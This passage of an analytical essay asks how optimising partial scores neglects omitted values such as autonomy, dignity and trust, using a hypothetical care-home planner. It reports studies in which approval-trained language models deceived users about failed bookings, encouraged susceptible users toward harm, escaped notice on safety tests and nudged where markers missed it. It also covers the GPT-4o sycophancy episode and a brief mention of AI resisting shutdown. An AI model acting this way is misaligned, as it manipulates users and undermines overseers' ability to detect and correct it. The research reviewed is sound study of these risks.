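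Training a reward model on more data improves the results it can produce, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a much larger "gold" model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then found the highest gold-model score that optimising against each reward model could reach. This score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. In the theory behind this formula, 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits some of the results about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but under either formula each further improvement takes many times more data than the last.

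These experiments support Christiano's claim about pressure, but they don't show what happens to a value that the score omits. They treat the gold model's judgment as the whole truth, and the learned reward goes wrong because it copies that judgment imperfectly. Suppose people replaced the gold model and none of them cared whether an answer left the reader able to make up her own mind. A perfect copy of their judgment would remove the fall in the curve, but it would still give her autonomy no weight. To find out what happens to an omitted value, researchers need raters who approve of things that are bad for them.

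### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on feedback from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then ran the conversations again with the new version.

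They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs.
- A user asks for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see that it has.
- A user asks a political question that gives away the user's own opinion.

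Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug-taking and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users were undecided about something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

That last result comes closest to a loss of autonomy. The user still makes the choice, but the model has removed the facts that might have changed it. If asked at the end of the conversation how she felt, she would probably answer positively.

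Not all real users are so easy to please with bad advice, so the researchers made some of the therapy users susceptible and the rest independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

This differs from Theorem 1, in which the planner sacrifices autonomy to free a scarce resource. Here nothing needs to be scarce, because a model that can tell its users apart can gain approval from the susceptible ones without losing any from the others. Suppose that 20 users in 1,000 are susceptible, and that harmful encouragement raises their approval rate from 30% to 90%. Average approval rises by only 1.2 percentage points, but training still favours the change because approval among other users doesn't fall. Anyone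 who looks only at the average will see a slightly better product.

Standard safety tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also missed the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and when only 2% of users had been susceptible, there was no difference.

The experiment is a limited test of planners. All the users were simulated, and in the advice conversations they reliably had a good experience after doing the harmful thing, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable. Approval also doesn't measure suffering, although a distress score based on what people report would depend on the same kind of answer. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a few people for a score without anyone intending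 it to.

### What real users reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial separately but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

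Before the release, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But users who compared it with the old version liked it, and that persuaded the company to launch, according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The episode shows that a sophisticated company can set aside a correct warning because the score looks good, though too many things changed at once to tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The repair was quick, perhaps because the model flattered nearly everyone and people complained in public. A model that misled only one user in fifty would have been much harder to catch.

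Evidence from 2026 suggests that real users sometimes approve of conversations that weaken their autonomy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace her own value judgments or lead her to act against her values. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send word for word.

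Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and their share had grown over time. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of them daily. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

The analysis used automated classification, and it assessed potential rather than actual harm because transcripts rarely show what users did next. People may also have given high ratings for comfort that helped them. Even so, a developer who rewarded a chatbot for ratings alone would, on average, reward it for conversations that put autonomy at risk.

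Experiments give better evidence about cause. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts in their lives with chatbots that were either more or less flattering. Those who got the more flattering version became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. Scores for trust and satisfaction would both have risen, although the chatbot was serving people worse. O'Neill pointed to this danger when she argued that people should aim for trustworthiness before trust.

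Over a longer period, a chatbot's effect on autonomy might come from the relationship itself. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) discuss chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. They distinguish what someone wants now from what she wants for herself on reflection, and give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. Optimising a companion for engagement, as XiaoIce's developers did, rewards it for serving what the user wants now. Such relationships also have no natural end, and some Replika users feel guilty about the idea of deleting their chatbots. Knox and colleagues present the links from engagement to lost autonomy as hypotheses for others to test.

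### What a language model already knows about dignity

The planner in Theorem 1 has no information except its score. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels, nursing manuals, court rulings and letters of complaint, and much of that writing is about dignity, consent and betrayal. People often give incomplete instructions and rely on shared understanding to fill the gaps. If the owners of a care home told a language model to reduce pain, it would probably infer that they didn't want tablets hidden in the porridge, just as a new human manager would.

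The objection gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. An AI that can run a care home well enough to find clever ways around a score needs a broad understanding of people, and that understanding should also make it easier to train towards a vague aim, such as treating residents with respect. On this view, neglecting omitted values is a fault of simple software. The cost algorithm had no concept of need to check its predictions against, whereas a language model does.

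Williams and colleagues' starting model supports this. Before they trained it on approval, it behaved well in almost all of their conversations, except some about harmful choices. It could already respond fairly well to a person with a drug problem, though nobody had put that into a score.

But there is a difference between telling a model about a score and training it on one. An instruction is something the model interprets using everything it has learned. Training changes the model itself, in whatever direction earns a higher score. What becomes of an omitted value then depends on which of these situations the model is in:

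- **It doesn't know the value.** The cost algorithm is an example. Better data or a better choice of what to predict may be enough.
- **It knows the value, but training doesn't reward it.** Whatever respect for the value the model has already learned may survive, or it may fade.
- **It knows the value, and training rewards violating it.** The model earns more by acting against what it has learned.

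The approval experiments mostly rewarded the model more for doing wrong, and its knowledge did little to stop it. That knowledge may even have made things worse. To identify susceptible users, the model had to detect signs that a person was dependent or easily led, the same signs a good therapist would use to protect that person.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to users. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so it can't establish a motive. But the result shows that a model can still talk about a person's good after training has changed how it treats them. An overseer who checked only whether the care planner's plans mentioned the residents' dignity could be badly misled.

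Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the total, to reinforce the model's earlier training. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the model's results on safety tests improved, which made the remaining harm harder to find.

The researchers had somewhat more success when a second model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. One version used a written list of principles, and another rated harm from 1 to 5 and dropped any conversation that scored above 2. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model being trained from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but that model learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The screening model was much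 worse at recognising this as harmful.

This matters for a widely used method in which developers train a model against written criteria and another model marks its output. The criteria can mention honesty or respect, and a model trained on a large amount of text will understand those words. But training rewards whatever the marker accepts. If the marker can detect lies but not nudges, training pushes the model away from lying and towards nudging.

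Much less is known about what happens to a value that training neither rewards nor penalises. In the approval experiments, the models' results on general safety tests did not change, which suggests that training on one kind of conversation can leave behaviour elsewhere largely intact. But Williams and colleagues also found that harmful habits learned in one setting often spread to others. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update also suggests that an unrewarded value can fade. If the main reward signal had been holding flattery in check, the model's good behaviour depended partly on continuing to be rewarded.

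When a planner has limited resources, training can easily penalise a value that the score leaves out. If staff are short, waiting while a resident buttons her own cardigan takes time that could go to relieving pain. The planner then scores worse on pain, so training discourages the waiting, even though nobody intended to penalise respect.

The harm depends on how much weight the planner still gives to the values its score omits. In the care-home version of Wang and Huang's model, residents were no worse off than at the start if the planner gave autonomy and trust about 35% of their proper weight. A language model's initial training might easily give them that much, but no one seems to have measured how much would remain after thousands of rounds of training on scores for pain and nutrition.

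The approval experiments can't settle this question for current systems because the models tested are small and old by the standards of 2026. Williams and colleagues saw the same rise in harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to one model. But learned values may be harder to train away in newer models, which may also be better at predicting what particular users or overseers will accept.

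There also seems to be no published experiment that gives a current model a ward or care home to run and trains it on a narrow welfare score. A good experiment would compare a model trained on the score with one that had only read it, first with plenty of staff and then with too few. If the trained model still asked residents when they wanted to get up, even when staff were short, that would strongly support the view that learned values survive this training.

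## Can dignity, autonomy and trust be added to the score?

The owners of the care home could reward the planner for respecting autonomy by adding it to the score, instead of hoping that this respect survives training. Researchers in social care, end-of-life care and global health have already turned autonomy and dignity into questions with numbered answers.

### Questionnaires about control and dignity

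The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) measures the quality of life of people who receive social care, at home or in a residential home. Smith, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) INT4 guidance*, describe the interview version. It asks about control over daily life, dignity, food and drink, personal cleanliness, safety, social contact, how people spend their time, and the state of their home. Under each heading the person picks one of four statements, and each statement has a weight. For control over daily life, the weights are 1.000 for as much control as the person wants, 0.919 for adequate control, 0.541 for some but not enough, and 0 for none. The interviewer adds up the eight weights and converts the total:

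Quality of life = 0.203 × total weight − 0.466

The best possible answers give 1.00 and the worst give −0.17. A score of 0 marks a life that the public considers no better than being dead.

A resident who picks the second-best statement under every heading scores 0.76. If the planner then sets a fixed bedtime for everyone, and she reports some control but not enough, her score falls to 0.68. The owners' average of pain relief and nutrition would not change. Control also has the widest range of the eight headings. Going from the best answer to the worst lowers the score by 0.20 for control, 0.14 for food and drink, and 0.12 for dignity.

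ASCOT defines dignity narrowly, as how the way someone is helped affects her sense of her own significance. In early interviews, some people instead described how it felt to need help at all, so the developers added a separate, unscored question about that. The narrow definition makes the answers clearer, but they reflect only disrespect that the person notices and minds. If dignity is a status, as Waldron argues, a carer who mocks a sleeping resident still wrongs her, even though her answer will not change.

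The ICECAP questionnaires are based on Sen's capability approach. The general version for adults has five questions, including one on autonomy, defined as being independent. A resident who directs every detail of her care but can't wash herself might therefore score low on autonomy.

Another version, the ICECAP Supportive Care Measure, is for people near death. *Valuing end-of-life care* gives the wording of its seven questions, which cover dignity and having a say as well as physical and emotional suffering. In *A Longer Life or a Quality Death?*, Skedgel, Mott and colleagues (2024) report the argument that QALYs put end-of-life care at a disadvantage, because such care is brief, rarely aims to prolong life, and may matter most for dignity, control and family relations.

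The World Health Organization (WHO) included dignity and autonomy in the score it used to rank 191 countries' health systems in 2000. *How Well do Health Systems Perform?*, a chapter of its *World Health Report 2000*, calls this part of the score "responsiveness", meaning how well a system treats people apart from its effect on their health. Its seven elements also included confidentiality and prompt attention. WHO later asked patients in dozens of countries about these elements.

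| Questionnaire | Autonomy | Dignity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCOT | How much control the person has over daily life | Whether the way people help her makes her feel better or worse about herself | No question |
| ICECAP, end of life | Whether she can influence where she lives, her treatment and who cares for her | Whether people treat her, speak to her and regard her beliefs with respect | No question |
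| WHO responsiveness | How far staff involved her in decisions about treatment | Whether staff greeted her and talked to her respectfully | No question |

Owners who adopted any of these three instruments unchanged would leave trust out of the score. ICECAP comes closest to covering it, with a question about being with people who care about you, but a resident may be very fond of a carer who lies to her. Researchers have written separate questionnaires about trust in one's doctor.

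### Who sets the weights

Netten and colleagues (2012) set ASCOT's weights in *Outcomes of social care for adults* using best-worst scaling. An interviewer describes a life under the eight headings and asks which feature is best and which is worst. The pattern of answers over many such choices shows how much each feature matters. The researchers interviewed 500 members of the public this way, and 458 people who used equipment services, such as the supply of aids for the home. They also gave 126 of the public a time trade-off task, which fixed the position of death on the scale.

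The weights for the end-of-life measure come from a survey of the general public, few of whom were dying. *Hospice patients can participate in carefully designed choice experiments* found that most patients could complete a short version of the task with an interviewer, and that dignity was important to them. Healthy people may misjudge life near death as they misjudged life in a wheelchair in Oregon, so it would be worth surveying more people who are dying.

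WHO's first weights had a weaker basis, an internet survey of 1,006 people, half of whom worked for WHO. Dignity, autonomy and confidentiality each received a sixth of the weight for responsiveness. The average level of responsiveness made up an eighth of the overall score, so autonomy's average level counted for about 2%.

WHO later asked 105,806 people in 41 countries which element mattered most to them. Valentine (2018), in *Measuring client-centered health care*, reports that 41% chose prompt attention, 22% dignity and 4% autonomy. The share choosing dignity ranged from 7% in the Nigerian survey to 53% in Syria, and such large differences led Valentine to advise against comparing countries on a single summary score. First choices also don't show how much weight people give each element, because someone who puts prompt attention first may value autonomy almost as much.

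Small changes in the weights can also matter. Almeida, Mendes Ribeiro and colleagues (2001) point out that WHO rounded the weights for its overall score to the nearest eighth. When one of them recalculated the score with the unrounded weights, half the countries moved by up to five places. WHO also had data on responsiveness from only 35 countries, and estimated it for the rest.

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed a more general method in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of situations that differed in a few aspects. One situation might offer slightly more freedom to choose and the other slightly better health. They used these choices to estimate how much people valued a small improvement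 in each aspect. Freedom received a high weight, along with family, health, security, living by one's values, happiness and life satisfaction.

This approach lets the people affected decide how much autonomy counts. It also gives some evidence that people value freedom separately from happiness, though a hedonist could say that they expect freedom to make them happier later. The main difficulty for a planner is that the weights apply to small changes from people's current situations. A resident with plenty of autonomy might give up a little of it for better meals, but a planner that maximises a simple weighted sum would apply the same rate to the rest of her autonomy, which she might not accept.

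### Tests that score AI assistants on autonomy

Other researchers score an AI's behaviour directly instead of asking people about their lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 chatbots supported human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape her future by her own actions. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another marked the replies by deducting points for specified faults. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding manipulation.

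The results show that autonomy is hard to reduce to one number. In the tests of important decisions, a user asks the chatbot to decide something like whether to quit a job, and the chatbot scores well if it hands the decision back. In the manipulation tests, a user holds an odd value, such as a strong preference for palindromes, and the chatbot scores well if it respects that preference over conventional benefits like money. Anthropic's models scored highest overall, but lowest of any company's on avoiding manipulation. A habit of pushing back seems to protect users' autonomy when they try to hand over a decision, but override it when they hold an unusual value. People also disagreed about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

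*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six exchanges. In one example, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course presses the chatbot to pick one, and the chatbot passes if it still invites her to weigh her own interests. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 43.9%. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these rates don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. The tests also don't measure whether real people end up with less control of their lives. But the owners of a care home could use them to compare two planners before trying either on residents.

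### The care planner with autonomy in its score

Suppose the owners now average the figures for pain relief, nutrition and autonomy but still omit trust. As before, the squares of the four levels can total at most 100.

| Goods in the score | Pain relief | Nutrition | Autonomy | Trust | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief and nutrition | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Pain relief, nutrition and autonomy | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
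| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Adding autonomy to the score recovers more than half of the value lost under the narrower score, but trust still falls to its minimum, by Theorem 1. Keeping trust at 5 would use 25 of the 100 units. The planner uses them for the other goods instead, which gain a total of 2.3 points while trust loses 5. The home that started at a true value of 18 still ends up slightly worse off, while the home that started at 14 gains 3.3 points.

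The planner might let every resident book her own bedtime on a tablet and send whichever carer is free. Residents would have more say than ever, but a different stranger would undress them every night.

The sum assumes that every point of autonomy or trust takes staff time. WHO's chapter suggests that respect for persons can be almost free, apart from some training, and reports that countries' scores for dignity, autonomy and confidentiality were unrelated to their health spending. If that is right, a planner with any reason to improve these things could often do so without reducing pain relief. This is more plausible for greeting a resident politely than for waiting while she buttons her own cardigan, which takes more staff time.

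### The list never ends

If owners add trust to the score, people will then point out that privacy, friendship and truthfulness are missing. WHO began with seven elements of responsiveness and had added an eighth, clear communication, by the time of its patient surveys. Valentine notes suggestions that warmth, empathy and coordination of care are still missing. ImpactBench already has 809 measures. If any omission is enough to make a score fail, adding measures won't save it, because something will still be left out.

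However, lengthening the list can be worthwhile even if it remains incomplete. Suppose eight equally valuable goods add up to true value under the same constraint. The best possible total is 28.3, and a planner that scores seven of them reaches 26.5, a shortfall of about 6%. Scoring three goods out of four leaves a shortfall of 13%. Each omission therefore matters less as the list grows if the goods add up, but if they multiply, a single omission still reduces true value to zero.

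The sum also depends on the missing good being no more important than the rest. People who draw up a list may well start with what is easiest to ask about rather than what matters most. Three separate teams produced instruments with a question on dignity and none on trust, but this is weak evidence that trust hardly matters.

### When dignity has a price

Once dignity has a weight, a large enough gain in something else can outweigh its loss, so it has what Kant called a price. ASCOT's weights show how large that gain must be. If the way people help a resident "sometimes undermines" how she feels about herself, the weight is 0.295. If it "completely undermines" how she feels, the weight is 0.263, only 0.032 lower. Moving from an adequately clean home to one as clean as she wants adds 0.083. A planner maximising this score would therefore let the help go from sometimes to completely undermining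 how she feels about herself if that made her adequately clean home as clean as she wants.

Netten's team designed the weights to value the effects of services, not to justify such trades, and few of the people they interviewed would approve of this one. Better weights could make humiliation count for more. But with any finite weight, enough gains elsewhere could still outweigh it, so the owners might instead set a minimum for dignity that the planner may not go below.

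A well-chosen minimum works in the care home. If the planner is scored only on pain relief and nutrition, but must keep autonomy and trust at 5 or more, it ends with all four at 5, the best possible state. The planner still pushes autonomy and trust as low as it can, which is now the minimum instead of zero, so the result depends on where the owners set it. With a minimum of 6, pain relief and nutrition reach only 3.7 each. With a minimum of 7, they reach only 1 each, so residents are starving and in pain despite high autonomy and trust, and true value is 16.

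Minimums also fail abruptly when resources shrink. A minimum of 6 for both goods needs 72 units, so if a budget cut reduced the limit from 100 units to 60, the planner couldn't meet both minimums and would have no rule for choosing which good to sacrifice. The owners would also still need to write good questions, because they would have to measure autonomy and trust well enough to know when the planner had broken the rule.

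A more extreme option is strict priority, which ranks one good above the others, so that no amount of pain relief can make up for the slightest loss of it. If the owners gave autonomy strict priority, the planner would raise it to 10 and leave everything else at 0, for a true value of 10, the worst result so far. Giving strict priority to avoiding particular violations, such as washing residents in front of one another, makes more sense, but it still causes trouble when the planner is uncertain whether a violation will happen. Suppose an extra hour of staff training would cut the yearly risk of such a wash from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. The planner would have to choose the training over an hour spent relieving someone's agony.

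The score could also multiply the goods instead of adding them. The United Nations' Human Development Index has combined health, education and income this way since 2010, so that a country can't easily make up for a very low figure in one with a high figure in another. A care planner scored on the product of all four goods would settle at 5 for each. But on the day a new home opened, before any resident had reason to trust the staff, the product would be zero, and relieving pain would not raise it.

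All of these rules require a judgment about how much one good is worth in terms of another. A minimum seems to work best for treatment that the owners can describe in advance and can almost always prevent without giving up too much else. Weights work better for everyday choices, such as whether a later breakfast is worth a slower drug round.

### Gaming the new answers

The new questions give a planner new ways to raise its score without helping residents. ASCOT's best answer on control is that a resident has as much "as I want". The planner can produce that answer by giving her more control or by teaching her to want less. The best answer on dignity is that the way people treat her makes her feel better about herself, which flattery might achieve. If the owners added a question about trust, a planner could raise that score by hiding mistakes. O'Neill's argument about trustworthiness implies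 that the owners would do better to record whether staff kept their promises.

WHO had a related problem even though no planner was trying to raise the figures. The experts who rated each country on responsiveness tended to give higher marks to countries with less political freedom, and government officials gave higher marks than independent informants. WHO adjusted for both biases statistically. That may correct comparisons between countries, but it can't identify which care-home residents said they were content because a carer was standing beside them.

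AI tests are just as vulnerable to gaming. A chatbot trained on the course-choice test could learn to ask "What matters most to you?" and then steer the learner to one course anyway. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their scores as targets.

A planner can fake a pain score too, so these problems don't make the new questions worse than the old ones. Leaving autonomy out because its measure is imperfect would give it a weight of zero, a much larger error than most cheating would cause. Private interviews by outsiders would help, as they would with pain, and owners could also compare the answers with what happens in the home. If residents report full control but everyone is in bed by seven, someone should find out why. A second measure like this makes cheating harder, as long as the planner isn't also rewarded for scoring well on it.

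### Damage from measuring

Measurement can harm autonomy and trust even when nobody cheats. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a version of this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students and gave one in each pair, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give any number of points to the other student, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a gift of at least 10 points or leave the agent free. Agents gave about 23 points on average when free and about 17.5 when forced. The requirement ruled out the smallest gifts, but many agents who would have been generous gave only the minimum or a little more.

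Agents who cut their contributions said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum, so that it no longer revealed what the principal thought. The size of the effect is uncertain. In four repetitions of the experiment, reported in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner found weaker negative reactions to control, mostly too small to cancel its benefit. The original study had also found that a minimum of 20 points made almost no difference to contributions.

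A carer is in a similar position if the planner requires her to log that she offered each resident a choice of bedtime. A careless carer may start offering the choice, but one who used to sit and talk with residents about the evening may now just read out the two options and tick the box.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued more broadly that governments had tried to restore trust in hospitals, schools and the police by setting targets and demanding records, and had chosen indicators because they were easy to measure and control. She said this left professionals with less time for the people they served, gave them more reason to be defensive, and in practice made them answer to regulators instead of the public. She compared such checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. Her argument rests mainly on examples, and she doubted that the public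 had become less trusting. Stafford is a difficult case for her view because patients there needed much more outside scrutiny.

The interview can also put pressure on residents. Smith and colleagues warn that ASCOT's questions may upset people, and tell interviewers to stress that people can refuse any of them. But a person who leaves even one scored question blank gets no score. A planner judged on the number of completed interviews would have a reason to press a resident who didn't want to discuss her dignity.

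The damage depends on how people use the answers. Falk and Kosfeld tested a compulsory minimum, not a survey. A carer has less reason to feel distrusted if an outsider talks to a few residents twice a year and no one's pay depends on the result. O'Neill still wanted accountability, but a more intelligent kind in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work and explain their judgment. Owners could follow her advice with any of these questionnaires if they used the answers to decide what to investigate and did not ask the planner to maximise the scores.

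## Can a planner use a partial score without maximising it to the limit?

If the owners of the care home don't want the planner to maximise its score, they have to tell it what to do instead. AI researchers have proposed several alternatives, but all of them require knowledge that the score doesn't supply, such as what a decent home looks like or whether this one is getting worse.

### Holding the omitted values fixed

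The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider lets the planner raise its score only in ways that leave every omitted attribute at its starting level. The owners would score the planner on true value, with autonomy and trust treated as constants. By Proposition 2, the score then equals true value in every state the planner can reach, so the planner can't raise one without raising the other.

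In the first care home, with autonomy and trust held at 6, the planner can raise pain relief and nutrition from 3 to at most 3.7 each, which increases true value from 18 to 19.5. The worse home, where pain relief and nutrition start at 1, ends in the same state and gains 5.5 points. But the rule also preserves low autonomy or trust. In a home where both start at 1, they stay at 1, and true value can't exceed 16.

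It is harder to know what the planner should leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that the attributes a score omits are presumably numerous and mostly unknown. Researchers have tried limiting how much an AI changes the world overall, on the theory that a planner that changes little will damage little. Such a limit requires a way to measure change, and physical change is a poor guide to what matters. Repainting sixty bedrooms is a large physical change that may bother nobody, while lying to a resident about her tablets involves no physical change. A strict limit would also block some of the good the planner is meant to do, because a resident who is no longer in pain sleeps less, talks more and wants to go out.

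### Revising the score as conditions change

Owners can also replace the score from time to time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the score, changes it or switches the planner off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the planner off immediately (Proposition 3), since it might destroy a great deal of autonomy for a trivial gain in pain relief. So they assume the planner is efficient, meaning it lowers an unscored attribute only when that frees resources for a scored one.

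Which attributes the owners should score then depends on each attribute's sensitivity. This is the rate at which true value rises with the attribute, divided by the rate at which resource use rises with it. In the care home, each point adds 1 to true value, and resource use rises at a rate of 2*s* when an attribute is at level *s*, so sensitivity is 1/(2*s*). At the start it is 1/6 for pain relief and nutrition and 1/12 for autonomy and trust. A little more staff time therefore does twice as much good when spent on pain relief or nutrition as when spent on autonomy or trust.

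By Theorem 3, if the score covers the most sensitive attributes and values them as true value does, any small rise in the score also raises true value, because the planner is moving resources from where they do less good to where they do more. So the owners' original score was right for the first home on its first day. Once pain relief and nutrition pass 5, autonomy and trust become the more sensitive pair, and the owners should score those instead.

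Proposition 4 extends this to a series of revisions, each of which is an improvement as long as the planner doesn't change the home too much between checks. The guarantee ends when too many attributes tie for most sensitive. If the score can cover only two goods and the planner happens to take resources from autonomy but not trust, then pain relief, nutrition and autonomy all reach 4.6 while trust stays at 6. True value is then 19.9, slightly below the best possible.

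To reach the best state, Proposition 5 combines revision with holding things fixed. At each step the owners score only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the planner must leave the others alone. If each step runs until the planner can gain no more, the first home needs four:

| Step | Scored attributes | Pain relief | Nutrition | Autonomy | Trust | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
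| Start | | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | Pain relief, autonomy | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| 2 | Nutrition, trust | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Pain relief, nutrition | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Autonomy, trust | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The planner reaches 20 without ever having more than two goods in its score. But Neth objects that the method requires the very measurements that the owners adopted a partial score to avoid. Any attribute may need to enter the score, so the owners must be able to measure all of them. To calculate sensitivities, they must also know how true value changes with each attribute, and to hold the unscored attributes constant, they must be able to tell when those change. Owners who could do all that could have scored all four goods from the beginning. The proofs also assume compactness, which Neth rejects.

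The objection holds for the proofs, but a rough version of the method requires less information. The owners don't have to know that trust is at 4.74, only that another hour of staff time would now do more for trust than for pain. They might learn that from a survey twice a year or from an experienced nurse. Neth accepts the general point that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent proxy failure.

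### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", needs less information because the owners only have to know whether true value is rising or falling. They build the best score they can, let the planner raise it, and stop as soon as life in the home starts to get worse. Then they try to build a better score and begin again. This limits the damage, but it doesn't guarantee the best state or even an improvement, because things may get worse from the first day.

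It can be hard to tell even whether true value is rising or falling. In the care home, true value peaks at 20 when the score is 5. At a score of 5.5 it is 19.9, a drop nobody would notice by walking around the building. At a score of 6, autonomy and trust have each lost a quarter of their level, yet true value is still 19.5. Because true value falls slowly at first, stopping somewhat late loses little of it. The steep losses come near the maximum score, and a planner that works quickly could get there between two inspections.

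Neth raises other difficulties. The harm may appear long after its cause, as when residents learn in November about a deception in March. Life in the home may get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a flu outbreak, or the planner may be doing good while something else does greater harm. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing score. An AI might also resist being switched off, and Neth cites some evidence of this in language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play.

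*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the owners' impression with a calculation. It treats the score and the true goal as two directions and measures their disagreement by the angle between them, θ. When θ is 0 degrees, the two rank all ways of behaving in the same order. A planner that moves directly along the score's direction gains as much score as possible for each unit of change in its behaviour. When it meets a constraint, it has to turn, and it gains less score for each further unit of change. Under the paper's rule, the planner stops once the gain per unit falls below sin θ times the maximum. Beyond that point, further change would make things worse for some goal within θ of the score, and that could be the true goal.

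The same geometry applies to the care home. Its score counts two of four equally valuable goods, so it is 45 degrees from true value, and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.71. The planner's gain per unit of change falls to 71% of the maximum when all four goods reach 5, so the rule stops it in the best possible state. Guessing the wrong angle does only moderate harm here. The planner would stop at a true value of 19.5 if the owners guessed 60 degrees, and at 19.3 if they guessed 30.

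Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 tests. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as going further might reduce the reward under any goal within the angle. If the true angle is larger than the designers think, the rule may give no protection. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive. For the care home, somebody has to look closely at how residents live before the planner starts.

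### Aiming for enough

A planner could also stop at a target that the owners set in advance. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that satisficing is more than a way to maximise with less effort. A satisficer changes its behaviour once it reaches an acceptable range, while a maximiser behaves the same way however well it is doing.

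If the care planner takes only as much autonomy and trust as it needs to reach its target, the first home ends up as follows:

| Target score | Pain relief and nutrition, each | Autonomy and trust, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

Any target from just above 3 to about 6.7 leaves the residents better off than at the start, so the owners don't need to know the ideal figure. They must still know which scores are achievable, because a planner with a target that no state of the home can reach, such as 8, behaves like a maximiser. In the 2026 paper, a simple learning rule has a related problem and never settles on a choice if its target is too high.

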